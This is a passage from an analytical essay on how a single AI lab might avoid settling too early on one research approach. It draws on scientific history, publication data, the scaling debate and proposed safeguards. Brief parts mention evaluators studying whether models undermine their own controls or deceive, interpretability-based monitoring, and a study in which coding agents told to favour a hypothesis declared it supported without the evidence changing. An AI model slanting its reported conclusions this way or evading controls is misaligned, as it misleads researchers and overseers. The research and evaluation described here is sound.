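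The government could afford this variety because delay would have cost far more. The official budget was $18 billion, though some officials estimated $26 billion to $30 billion. D'Souza and colleagues cite forecasts that the pandemic would cost the country about $26 billion a day. They also stress that the government built on a decade of publicly funded research and that crash programmes rarely produce new basic science. The emergency organisation lasted about a year, and the government was slow to develop vaccines for later variants.

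### Theory, spare approaches and critics

LIGO, the Fifth Generation programme and the Human Brain Project each committed to one approach for years. LIGO's scientists could calculate what a working detector would measure. The Japanese engineers had no theory that established whether inference was the basis of intelligence, and Markram had none that established how much cellular detail a brain simulation needed. The Fifth Generation programme and the Human Brain Project needed cheap trials of several ideas more than a large machine or a single plan. Even a project based on settled theory can lose its funding, as the Super Collider did.

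Backup approaches were cheap in the genome and vaccine projects because a rival needed a company and some equipment rather than a new 87-kilometre tunnel. ITER's members could not reasonably build a second machine of that size. They could at best support smaller experiments, such as the 600-metre detector in LIGO's case, and accept that some questions would remain open.

Critics also had different kinds of power. Neuroscientists could refuse to cooperate with the Human Brain Project, and its managers had to negotiate. Venter could try the method that the public project had rejected. Members of Congress who disliked the Super Collider could cut its budget or cancel it, but they had no practical way to vote for a better collider.

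## How varied frontier AI research is now

Neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI models, were a minority approach for most of their history. A neural network is a program made of many simple units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. By 1971, most AI researchers preferred to write explicit rules based on human knowledge, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 news article in Transformer.

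The largest sponsors backed the majority approach. ARPA (later DARPA) mainly funded rule-based programs, and in the 1980s it put large sums into expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. Japan's Fifth Generation programme backed logic programming at the same time. Neural networks revived in the mid-1980s with help from smaller sponsors, including the US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation, and then lost favour again. Even NeurIPS, a conference that began in 1987 mainly for work on neural networks, turned to Bayesian methods, which calculate probabilities from explicit assumptions, according to *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025).

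The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped keep the approach going. It supports small groups of scientists for years, mostly by paying for meetings and research time rather than laboratories. Geoffrey Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with its support. In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a programme on neural computation under Hinton, whose members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The three later credited the group CIFAR brought together with reviving interest, around 2006, in deep networks, which have many layers of units. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a deep network in an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best entry.

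Neural network research had other supporters besides CIFAR. At Bell Labs, LeCun had built networks that read handwritten cheques, in the same department where colleagues developed a leading rival method. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) adds that the US government funded alternative approaches long before anyone could tell which would become dominant. Neural networks might therefore have survived without CIFAR, though probably with fewer people working on them.

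Neural network research was also cheap to continue. The 2012 network trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so a university group could run the decisive test itself. Livermore's mirror fusion researchers could not run such a test themselves, and people with an alternative to today's language models may not be able to either.

### Measurements of variety

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure how varied the field is. The paper uses software to sort AI papers from a large online repository into topics, then calculates how evenly the papers are spread across topics and how different the topics are. Two of its three measures of variety rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from 2017, while the third rose earlier and levelled off. The deep-learning boom therefore broadened the field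 at first, as people found new uses for the method.

Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company samples were less varied on every measure. The gap was less certain when they compared individual organisations and allowed for the number of papers each had published. Universities such as MIT and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations in that comparison, as were Google and Microsoft. Organisations that published more also covered more topics. A sole lab could plausibly be broader than any one of today's labs and still be narrower than all of them together.

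Their data end in 2020, before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured how much randomly chosen pairs of papers differed in vocabulary. Computer science papers became more alike at an almost steady rate from 2015, slowing slightly after 2021. Physics and mathematics hardly changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

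Their measure covers all of computer science, so it could fall even if AI research became more varied. Suppose AI's share of computer science papers grew from 20% to 60%. The chance that two randomly chosen papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 36%, so the average pair would look more alike.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword. In 2025, 3,720 did, or about a fifth of that year's papers.

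| Topic | Earlier count | Papers in 2025 | Share of 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 944 (2023) | 3,720 | 19% |
| Diffusion models, used mainly to generate images | 757 (2023) | 2,101 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 138 (2017) | 1,202 | 6% |
| State space models, an alternative to the transformer | 3 (2023) | 42 | 0.2% |
| World models, which predict how an environment will change | 4 (2023) | 40 | 0.2% |

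The table understates the last two topics because Khanbayov and Kurban counted a single keyword for each, but groups of related keywords for the first three. It still shows that researchers were publishing on other subjects, and that reinforcement learning kept about the same share of a much larger field. But a growing number of reinforcement-learning papers are probably about improving language models, and diffusion models are neural networks too. Most of the variety in the table is therefore within deep learning, which had become the norm at the main conferences by then. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that two older machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, had converged on the topics of ICLR, which LeCun and Bengio had founded for deep learning in 2013.

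All these studies count published papers, but frontier labs keep much of their most valuable work secret and do not routinely disclose how they divide their computing power among approaches. A lab could run a serious programme on a rival design without publishing anything about it, or publish widely on subjects that get almost none of its computing power.

### The dispute over scaling

The main technical disagreement is about scaling, which means making a model more capable by training it with more computing power and data. Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next word or word fragment in enormous amounts of text.

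In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Most of the survey's 475 respondents were academics, and they chose which subjects to answer questions about. Only 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body (AAAI, 2025). Doubts about scaling were thus common early in 2025, but those who held them did not necessarily want to abandon neural networks and may have expected a few additions to be enough.

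LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, wants a larger change. According to Transformer, he said before leaving that larger language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and still makes odd mistakes. His proposed design would learn a compressed description of its surroundings that leaves out unimportant detail, then predict how that description would change if the system acted, instead of predicting every word or pixel. A robot using an early version moved objects it had never seen.

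In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) challenge the goal as well as the method. They argue that no system with limited resources can be best at everything, so researchers should judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. This is a useful test to add, because a rival to language models could learn quickly and still score badly on the broad exams that language models now pass. The argument is weaker as a case against language models, since a system can use resources efficiently enough without being the best possible at each task.

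Other critics want different changes. Vaishak Belle and the psychologist Gary Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* for combining neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning research from 2013 to 2026, wants systems to learn from their own experience without imitating people. His earlier program AlphaZero beat the best chess software after learning only by playing itself. According to Scientific American, many researchers see the dominance of neural networks as an "unhealthy monopoly".

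The dominant approach has the stronger record. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometric conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

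These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only recombine what they have read. Yuan Cao, who runs a start-up that combines language models with symbolic methods, told Transformer that a language model is like a dense net that always has small holes. Despite such gaps, language models now seem able to do a great deal of original mathematics. The results bear less on LeCun's complaint, because a proof does not require a model to learn a physical skill from a few hours of practice.

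The winning approach now also uses methods from rival approaches. Labs train language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to large numbers of coding and mathematics problems. The Riemann proof was written so that a computer could check each step with formal logic, a symbolic method. In 2025, Jensen and colleagues listed teams of cooperating AI agents among six possible successors to current AI, and companies now build such teams out of language models. Both sides can therefore claim some credit, and a prediction that "scaling alone" will fail is now hard to test because no leading lab relies on scaling alone.

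Language models have improved for years on tasks that people can check, so it is unsurprising that labs have moved money towards them. Convergence on a method that keeps working is not evidence of premature convergence. The case for worry would be much stronger if a rival method learned more than a language model from the same data and computing power in small experiments, and still nobody would fund a larger experiment. It would also be a bad sign if progress slowed for several model generations while labs kept dividing their budgets as before. Internal records could show whether managers had closed projects before the tests meant to decide their future. The public evidence covers little of this, so it cannot rule out premature convergence.

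The leading labs are not certain that the present recipe is enough. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has said there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 network and co-founded OpenAI, says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". So competing labs do some exploring, although nobody outside them knows how much.

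### Money and computing power for alternatives

Investors have given some of the dissenters substantial backing. Transformer reports that LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion without any plan to earn revenue, and that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, also raised over $1 billion. Cao's company raised only $13.5 million, while World Labs, which builds world models and was founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion. The head of AMI Labs has joked that every company will soon call itself a world-model company to raise money.

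A billion dollars can fund many small experiments, but it would not last long at the largest scale. The forecasting company FutureSearch describes a contract under which another start-up, Reflection AI, pays $150 million a month to rent chips. At that price, $1 billion would last less than seven months. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Ineffable Intelligence will have 0.11 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, enough to run about 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

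Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world total has since reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Even if each newer chip does the work of three H100s, Ineffable Intelligence would have less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used three years earlier. The gap is probably growing, since Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

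By the same estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest can be rented, though it has few owners. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that five large cloud companies held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A start-up with a promising small result can still look for an investor and for chips to rent. If a single national project had first claim on the chips, funding alone would not be enough to get them.

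### Two labs that changed direction

Until 2023 Google had two large AI laboratories. Google Brain had invented the transformer, while DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, was best known for reinforcement learning and game-playing programs. OpenAI then used the transformer to build ChatGPT, and both Google laboratories hurried to catch up. In April 2023 Google merged them into Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one team with Google's computing resources would make faster progress. The merged laboratory's first big project was Gemini, a single family of models to replace the two laboratories' separate efforts.

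It was a reasonable decision for a company that had fallen behind, since two teams were using scarce chips to train similar models. It probably also removed a useful check. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published formulas for the best model size at a given training budget, and the industry built very large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022 a DeepMind team retested this and found that a model a quarter of the size did better when trained on far more text with about the same amount of computation. The larger model was also DeepMind's, so one laboratory can correct itself. But the 2020 formulas came from OpenAI, so nobody at DeepMind had a reputation to protect by defending them.

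Google now uses reinforcement learning as part of training its language models, and it started new work on world models in 2025. But the older idea that intelligence could come from trial and error without human text lost its central place there. Silver left to pursue that idea with funding from investors independent of Google. If there had been only one lab, he would have had to persuade his employer to back the idea just after it had chosen a different approach.

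Anthropic's change was smaller and very recent. Its interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks, and had hoped eventually to explain them completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the team was shifting towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Explaining a model completely had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text was going better. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

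The team had tried the ambitious version for years and gave a technical reason for leaving it, so its decision was better founded than the mirror shutdown. The 18-month horizon is more worrying for lock-in. It suits a company that expects dangerous models soon, but it would exclude almost any approach that needed a decade of basic research, as neural networks did.

Others are still working on the problem. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 conference papers from 2023 on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal algorithms, and 100 from 2025. Many outsiders can do this research on models whose weights are public. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved towards more immediately practical goals in late 2025, so two of the best-equipped groups have made a similar choice. If the remaining questions concern only the largest secret models, university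 researchers may be unable to answer them.

### When AI systems do the research

Labs increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. This could make research more varied, because models are cheap to run and can work on unpopular ideas without risking a career. It could also make research less varied if the models all suggest the same ideas.

The largest study of AI in science found that papers using AI covered a somewhat narrower range of research. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then compared how much of that space equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers covered.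 The AI papers covered 4.63% less. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, so using it made sense for them even if it narrowed their field.

Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. This would matter in a frontier lab, which has far more data on language models than on any rival approach. But most of the papers they studied used older forms of machine learning, and the study excluded computer science. Papers that use the same tools also share some vocabulary, which could explain part of the difference the study found, which was under 5%.

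More recent results are mixed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, especially when scientists adapted AI to their subject. This is compatible with the findings of Hao and colleagues, since each paper can combine ideas in a new way even if all of them concentrate on the same few subjects. Bekkerman and colleagues found no general drop in variety after language models arrived in 2022. Most of an apparent rise in similarity among biomedical papers disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about matters like licences and author contributions. Language models have evidently not homogenised science so far, but most scientists in these years used them as assistants and still chose their own questions.

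*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI carries out the whole analysis. In an earlier study, 73 human teams had all analyzed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. They ran each agent 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs, and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

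Neither agent settled on one standard analysis. Claude Code produced 1,058 statistical models, Codex 359 and the human teams 342, and the estimates were broadly similar. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents match or exceed human variety. That is fair for the number of models, but their measure of overlap between models is less encouraging. For each pair of models, they divided the number of methodological choices the two shared by the number that appeared in either.

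| Models compared | Typical overlap in choices |
|---|---|
| Human teams with each other | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code with itself | about 0.45 |
| Codex with itself | 0.70 |
| Claude Code with Codex | 0.55 |
| Claude Code with human teams | 0.38 |
| Codex with human teams | 0.45 |

By this measure, Codex was much more repetitive than people, while Claude Code was about as varied as they were. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams, even though competing companies built them. Both often left out countries that human teams included. Replacing a field's human researchers with agents from two companies might therefore produce less independent research than expected.

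Instructions changed the agents' conclusions more than their calculations. When Claude Code was told to pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although its estimates barely changed. Codex did so in five runs, up from three. Telling the agents only that the researcher held a strong opinion had little effect. If a research director wrote a preferred answer into the instructions for thousands of agents, they could all report support for it, and someone who read only their conclusions would see a strong consensus.

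The experiment fixed the question and the data in advance, so it did not test whether agents would propose different lines of research. That matters more for lock-in, and there is still little evidence about it.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that breakthroughs will come from teams of AI agents that differ in how they reason. Such teams would search more widely and take longer to agree. The argument relies on models of human groups, such as Zollman's, and has the same limits. They add that today's teams of agents do not yet have this kind of diversity. A lab can call one copy of a model the planner and another the critic, but both copies learned from the same data and the same rewards.

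A lab that used only its own models as researchers could repeat a single set of judgements many times. Suppose 20 researchers consider a good but unfamiliar approach, and each has a 10% chance of recommending a trial. If they judge independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will recommend it. If they always agree, the chance stays at 10% however many there are. Real copies of a model would fall somewhere in between, because a model's answers vary from run to run and depend on what it has been asked to read.

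The judgements could also pass from one generation of models to the next. A lab's models learn about research partly from its past experiments, most of which would concern the dominant approach. The models would then be best at improving that approach and would propose more experiments of the same kind, and the records of those experiments would train their successors. If the same model reviewed the proposals, it would probably miss the same things it missed when writing them. Today, a competitor with different models and a different history has some chance of noticing what the first lab has missed.

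## Ways to keep a sole AI lab from settling too early

A sole AI lab would have no competitor to notice what it had missed, so it would need other protection against settling on one approach too soon. The models and the history suggest nine safeguards. Each would use chips or people that the lab's leaders would rather give to the approach they expect to win, so under pressure they might quietly drop the safeguard. Outsiders would therefore need a way to tell when a safeguard had stopped working.

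### Two laboratories under one sponsor

The sponsor could run two laboratories with separate directors and staff, as the US government did for nuclear weapons after opening Livermore. Each director would have to be free to train a model that the other considered a waste of time. Each laboratory would also need its own chips, because whoever controlled a shared pool could settle any argument between the two.

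Splitting the chips between two laboratories makes the largest possible training run smaller. Suppose the project's computing power grows fourfold each year, the rate at which Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising. A laboratory with half the chips would reach a given size of training run six months later than an undivided project. But the second laboratory could be much smaller, as Livermore was at first. If it had a fifth of the chips, the larger laboratory would be only about two months behind an undivided project.

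The most likely failure is that the two laboratories drift towards the same approach. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that developers who top a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) attract investment, talent and customers, which encourages everyone to pursue the same goal. If one benchmark decided both budgets, the two laboratories would probably build similar models. The sponsor could instead ask one for the most capable model and the other for systems that learn from much less data. Warning signs would include shared training data, joint training runs and a growing overlap in methods. The sponsor might also merge the laboratories if it felt it was behind, as Google did in 2023.

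Rivalry between teams can also reduce safety. Forethought notes that teams within a single project could still race each other, and avoiding a race is one of the main reasons people give for having a single project.

### A reserved share of computing power

A single laboratory could set aside part of its computing power for minority approaches. Suppose the main approach gets 80% and four others get 5% each, and each of the four has a 10% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, all four fail with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so there is a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption and succeed or fail together, that chance is 10%. If the two situations are equally likely, the overall chance of at least one success is 22%.

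With computing power growing fourfold a year, this reserve would keep the main approach about two months behind where it would otherwise be. The delay would not grow, because the main approach would always have 80% of the computing power it could have had. For the reserve to be worthwhile on speed alone, a success would have to save the project nearly six months on average, or more than 19 months if the approaches were fully correlated. The 10% is only an assumption, but the comparison shows why the lab should look for approaches that would fail for different reasons, as Operation Warp Speed did with its vaccine technologies.

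The lab could divide one of the four shares into 50 small grants, each worth 0.1% of its computing power, and award them by lottery among proposals that passed a basic safety and feasibility check. A sole lab with a tenth of the world's AI computing power would have the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips, so each grant would provide about 2,000. By comparison, Hinton's students trained their 2012 network on two graphics cards. As in Avin's simulation, a lottery suits many small projects better than a few large ones.

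Managers could weaken the reserve by borrowing its chips before a deadline or by relabelling small variations of the main approach as alternatives. The lab could detect borrowing from usage records. To detect relabelling, it could ask outsiders to sort a mix of project descriptions by approach without telling them which budget funded each project. If they could not tell the reserve's projects from the others, the reserve would not be adding much variety.

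### Approaches that need a large trial

Each minority approach in this budget has one-sixteenth of the main approach's computing power. At fourfold annual growth, the main approach had that much two years earlier. Managers should therefore compare a minority approach with the main approach's results from that time, because comparing it with the latest model might leave them unfairly disappointed.

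Even that comparison could mislead them. Suppose the main approach starts with an error rate of 30% and cuts it by a tenth each time computing power rises tenfold, while a new approach starts at 40% but cuts its error rate by a fifth each time.

| Computing power (smallest trial = 1) | Main approach's error rate | New approach's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 32.0% |
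| 100 | 24.3% | 25.6% |
| 1,000 | 21.9% | 20.5% |

If the lab runs the main approach at size 1,000, a 5% share lets the new approach reach a size of about 62. The new approach's error rate at that size is 26.8%, while the main approach's was 24.8% at the same size and is now 21.9%. The new approach looks worse on both comparisons, although it would have the lower error rate at full size. Three or four small trials would show that its error rate falls faster as size increases, so the lab should judge minority approaches partly by their trend.

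Trends do not help if an approach shows almost no benefit until it reaches a certain size. If that size is a quarter of the main run, four trials with 5% each have no chance of success, while a single trial with the whole 20% has a 10% chance. The lab could restore the 34% chance by giving each of the four approaches the whole reserve for a year, but this would take four years, and the lab would have to sustain the later approaches until their turn.

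Testing an approach that needs a full-size run would require the lab's main computers. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a company with close competitors can wait that long, a sole lab could probably spare its computers for a few weeks every year or two. That is enough time for only one large trial, so someone would still have to choose which approach to test.

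The best basis for that choice is a theory that predicts when the approach should start working, as LIGO's scientists had for their detectors. Supporters of each approach could write down what they expect to see at each smaller size, and the lab could favor the approaches whose predictions came true. Some good approaches will have no such theory and no early results. With a 5% share, the lab cannot tell them from approaches that will never work, and it will probably lose most of them.

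### Rules for dropping an approach

Before a trial begins, the lab should record which results would count as a failure and how many failures would end the work. Requiring several failures means running some extra trials but, as in the earlier calculation, makes the lab much less likely to abandon the better approach.

A trial in an AI lab can easily fail because of a programming mistake or poor settings. So at least two teams should test the approach, each with its own code and a fixed amount of time to adjust it. This is expensive for large models but affordable for small ones. The Howard Hughes scientists took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers, so a lab that reviewed every project each quarter could end many good ones too soon.

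A sole AI lab should set tests for its main approach as well as for the alternatives. Otherwise, it could have the same problem as Japan's Fifth Generation programme, which had no good way to reject its central hypothesis. Shutting down the main approach after three disappointing models would be unrealistic, but the lab could agree in advance to reduce that approach's share of resources from 80% to 60%.

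Rules for stopping projects fail when managers change them after seeing the results. The lab could publish how many times it changed the rules and whether the changes helped the main approach or its rivals. A rule that never stops a project also fails, because it leaves no room in the reserve for new ones.

### Approval for small trials

A researcher who wants to try an unfamiliar idea on a few hundred chips should need permission from only one of several independent managers, and could ask another if one refused. Larger trials would need approval from more managers.

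This would let through many bad ideas, but small trials use little computing power. Suppose the four reviewers from the earlier example consider 100 proposals, 20 of them good. If a proposal needed approval from all four in turn, about nine would go ahead, including eight of the good ones. If any one reviewer could approve a trial, about 81 would go ahead, including all 20 good ones. If each trial used 0.01% of the lab's yearly computing power, the second rule would use about 0.7% more of that yearly total than the first.

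The lab would still need to check safety separately, without judging whether the idea was promising. Otherwise a cautious reviewer could use safety as an excuse to reject an idea for being strange. The lab could keep a record of how long proposals waited, who refused them and why. If nearly all the approved trials extended the main approach, researchers might have stopped proposing anything else. Anonymous surveys could help detect this, since a record of refusals leaves out ideas that nobody submitted.

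Easy approval for small trials is also much less useful if moving to a larger test is too hard. A lab could approve hundreds of small trials and never give any of them the computing power for a larger test, so it should track how many move up from each size to the next.

### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders could keep testing approaches that the lab had rejected, but they would probably need access to its results, its models and enough computing power. As with Bell's patents, knowledge alone would often not be enough, since a university gets little from a published method that it can't afford to test.

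Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt a central project's models and compete to sell them. This would create more products, but all of them would share the project's basic approach. To preserve alternatives, outsiders would need to train models from scratch. Forethought's later draft treaty would require permission for large training runs. It also lists, among the duties of member countries, oversight to verify that outsiders are not giving a model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Outsiders therefore could not develop their own models to do AI research at that scale, even if their methods were very different.

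Public computing programmes already provide part of this safeguard. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government computers and on computers donated by companies. Britain opened a public supercomputer for AI, Isambard-AI, in 2025. These programmes affect the direction of research because applicants propose their own projects, but they are small. Isambard-AI opened with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, less than 0.03% of the world's current AI computing power, so it can support early tests but not frontier training runs.

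A sole lab could reserve time on its computers for outsiders and let someone else choose the projects. This would take up chips and staff time, and it would increase the risk of leaks. The arrangement would be failing if outsiders only adapted the lab's existing models, or if the lab blocked publication of results that favoured a rival approach.

### Reviewers who can move money

Advice is easy to ignore, so independent reviewers would need to control some of the budget. They might be allowed to move up to 5% of the lab's computing power each year from the main approach to an alternative, without the director's consent. A legislature could appoint the reviewers for fixed terms and pay for their technical staff.

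The closest precedent is the Human Brain Project's mediation committee, whose recommendations had influence because the project needed another round of funding. The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would be stronger because Congress would give it legal authority over new training runs. It could stop a dangerous run but not start work on a neglected approach.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a channel for technical staff to raise dissent, which would have to resolve each complaint as well as record it. A representative could speak for the employee, who would remain anonymous. The proposed channel covers safety risks, but the lab could easily extend it to complaints from researchers who think managers have misjudged an approach.

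AI companies have recently let in some outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices to assess risk, using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its conclusions, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

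METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has come closest to examining research itself. It found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reports. METR assessed the speed of research, but not whether Anthropic was pursuing the right approach. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. A sole lab would have fewer competitors to worry about, but it could still cite the threat of foreign spies as a reason to remove such evidence.

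OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and covers alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of the group's staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry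 it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

None of these announcements gives the evaluators the job of judging the choice of research approach or the power to move money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic even on safety, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges underrates the value of publishing what evaluators find, but the concern is serious for a panel with power over a sole lab's budget, since most people qualified to join it would have worked at the lab or might want to.

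Such a panel could also be wrong, or favour scientists who are good at presenting their work. Capping the money it can move at 5% a year would limit the damage. If the panel never moved any money, or if its members regularly took jobs at the lab, the sponsor should suspect that it had lost its independence.

### Keeping dropped approaches usable

When the lab drops an approach, it should keep the code, data, trained models and records of failed experiments, along with a few people who know how to use them. Los Alamos had kept a small group working on implosion, so it could turn to that method within weeks. Oak Ridge's reports alone were enough to revive the molten-salt reactor, but the revival was slow.

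A lab with 5,000 employees could keep five people on each of 20 dropped approaches using only 2% of its staff. AI agents could probably help update old code for new computers. It is harder to keep good researchers interested in work their employer has rejected, so they should be free to spend most of their time on something else.

The archives of a research approach become useless gradually, and nobody may notice until the lab needs them. Each year, the lab could ask the remaining staff to reproduce the approach's best earlier result within a month. If they failed, the lab would know it had lost something and could decide whether to pay to recover it. Storing a copy with another institution would guard against deliberate destruction but give thieves another target.

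### Research agents that differ

A lab that uses AI to choose and run experiments also needs variety among its AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a study in which people who brainstormed with a language model produced less varied ideas than those who worked without one.

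Singer and Garzino Demo describe several ways to make AI agents differ. The easiest is to increase the randomness of a model's answers. A lab can also tell copies of a model to adopt different perspectives, such as those of an economist and a political theorist. Training models on different data or building them with different designs creates the greatest differences and makes the models less likely to share mistakes. They argue that a "mixture of experts" model, which sends parts of a task to specialised components, does not provide this independence because the components train together towards one goal.

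They expect the costs of such variety to be manageable and often negligible. That seems right for different instructions, but training another frontier model from scratch could be extremely expensive. In the 80% budget, an agent built on a minority approach would have a sixteenth of the computing power and would probably be a weaker researcher. A lab formed by merging several companies could more cheaply keep each company's last model running as a separate reviewer.

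The agents also need some separation. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that groups of AI agents can converge too early because of how they interact. Its system, DivAlign, generates research ideas suited to each scientist and then selects a set with less overlap. A lab could keep groups of agents from seeing each other's results until each group had written a plan. Singer and Garzino Demo warn that a cautious manager agent might otherwise suppress an unusual idea before anyone developed it.

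Managers could test whether the agents' agreement is good evidence by giving them old research problems in which the successful approach had looked unpromising. If hundreds of agents all rejected that approach, the lab would know that their agreement was weak evidence. The test needs models that were not trained on the outcome. Today's models have training data that covers most famous discoveries, so the lab might have to use its own unpublished projects.

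A waiting period between generations of models could also help, though its supporters propose it for another reason. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, which Amodei said it might extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short and imagines six more generations once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six of the recommended length would add 12 to 18 months.

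In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of them concerns which research approaches a lab pursues. But a lab could use the extra time from a slower pace to protect variety by having people and older models write the next research plan before the new model saw it. If the new model then recommended dropping an approach, managers could compare that recommendation with the earlier plan.

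### An end date for the monopoly

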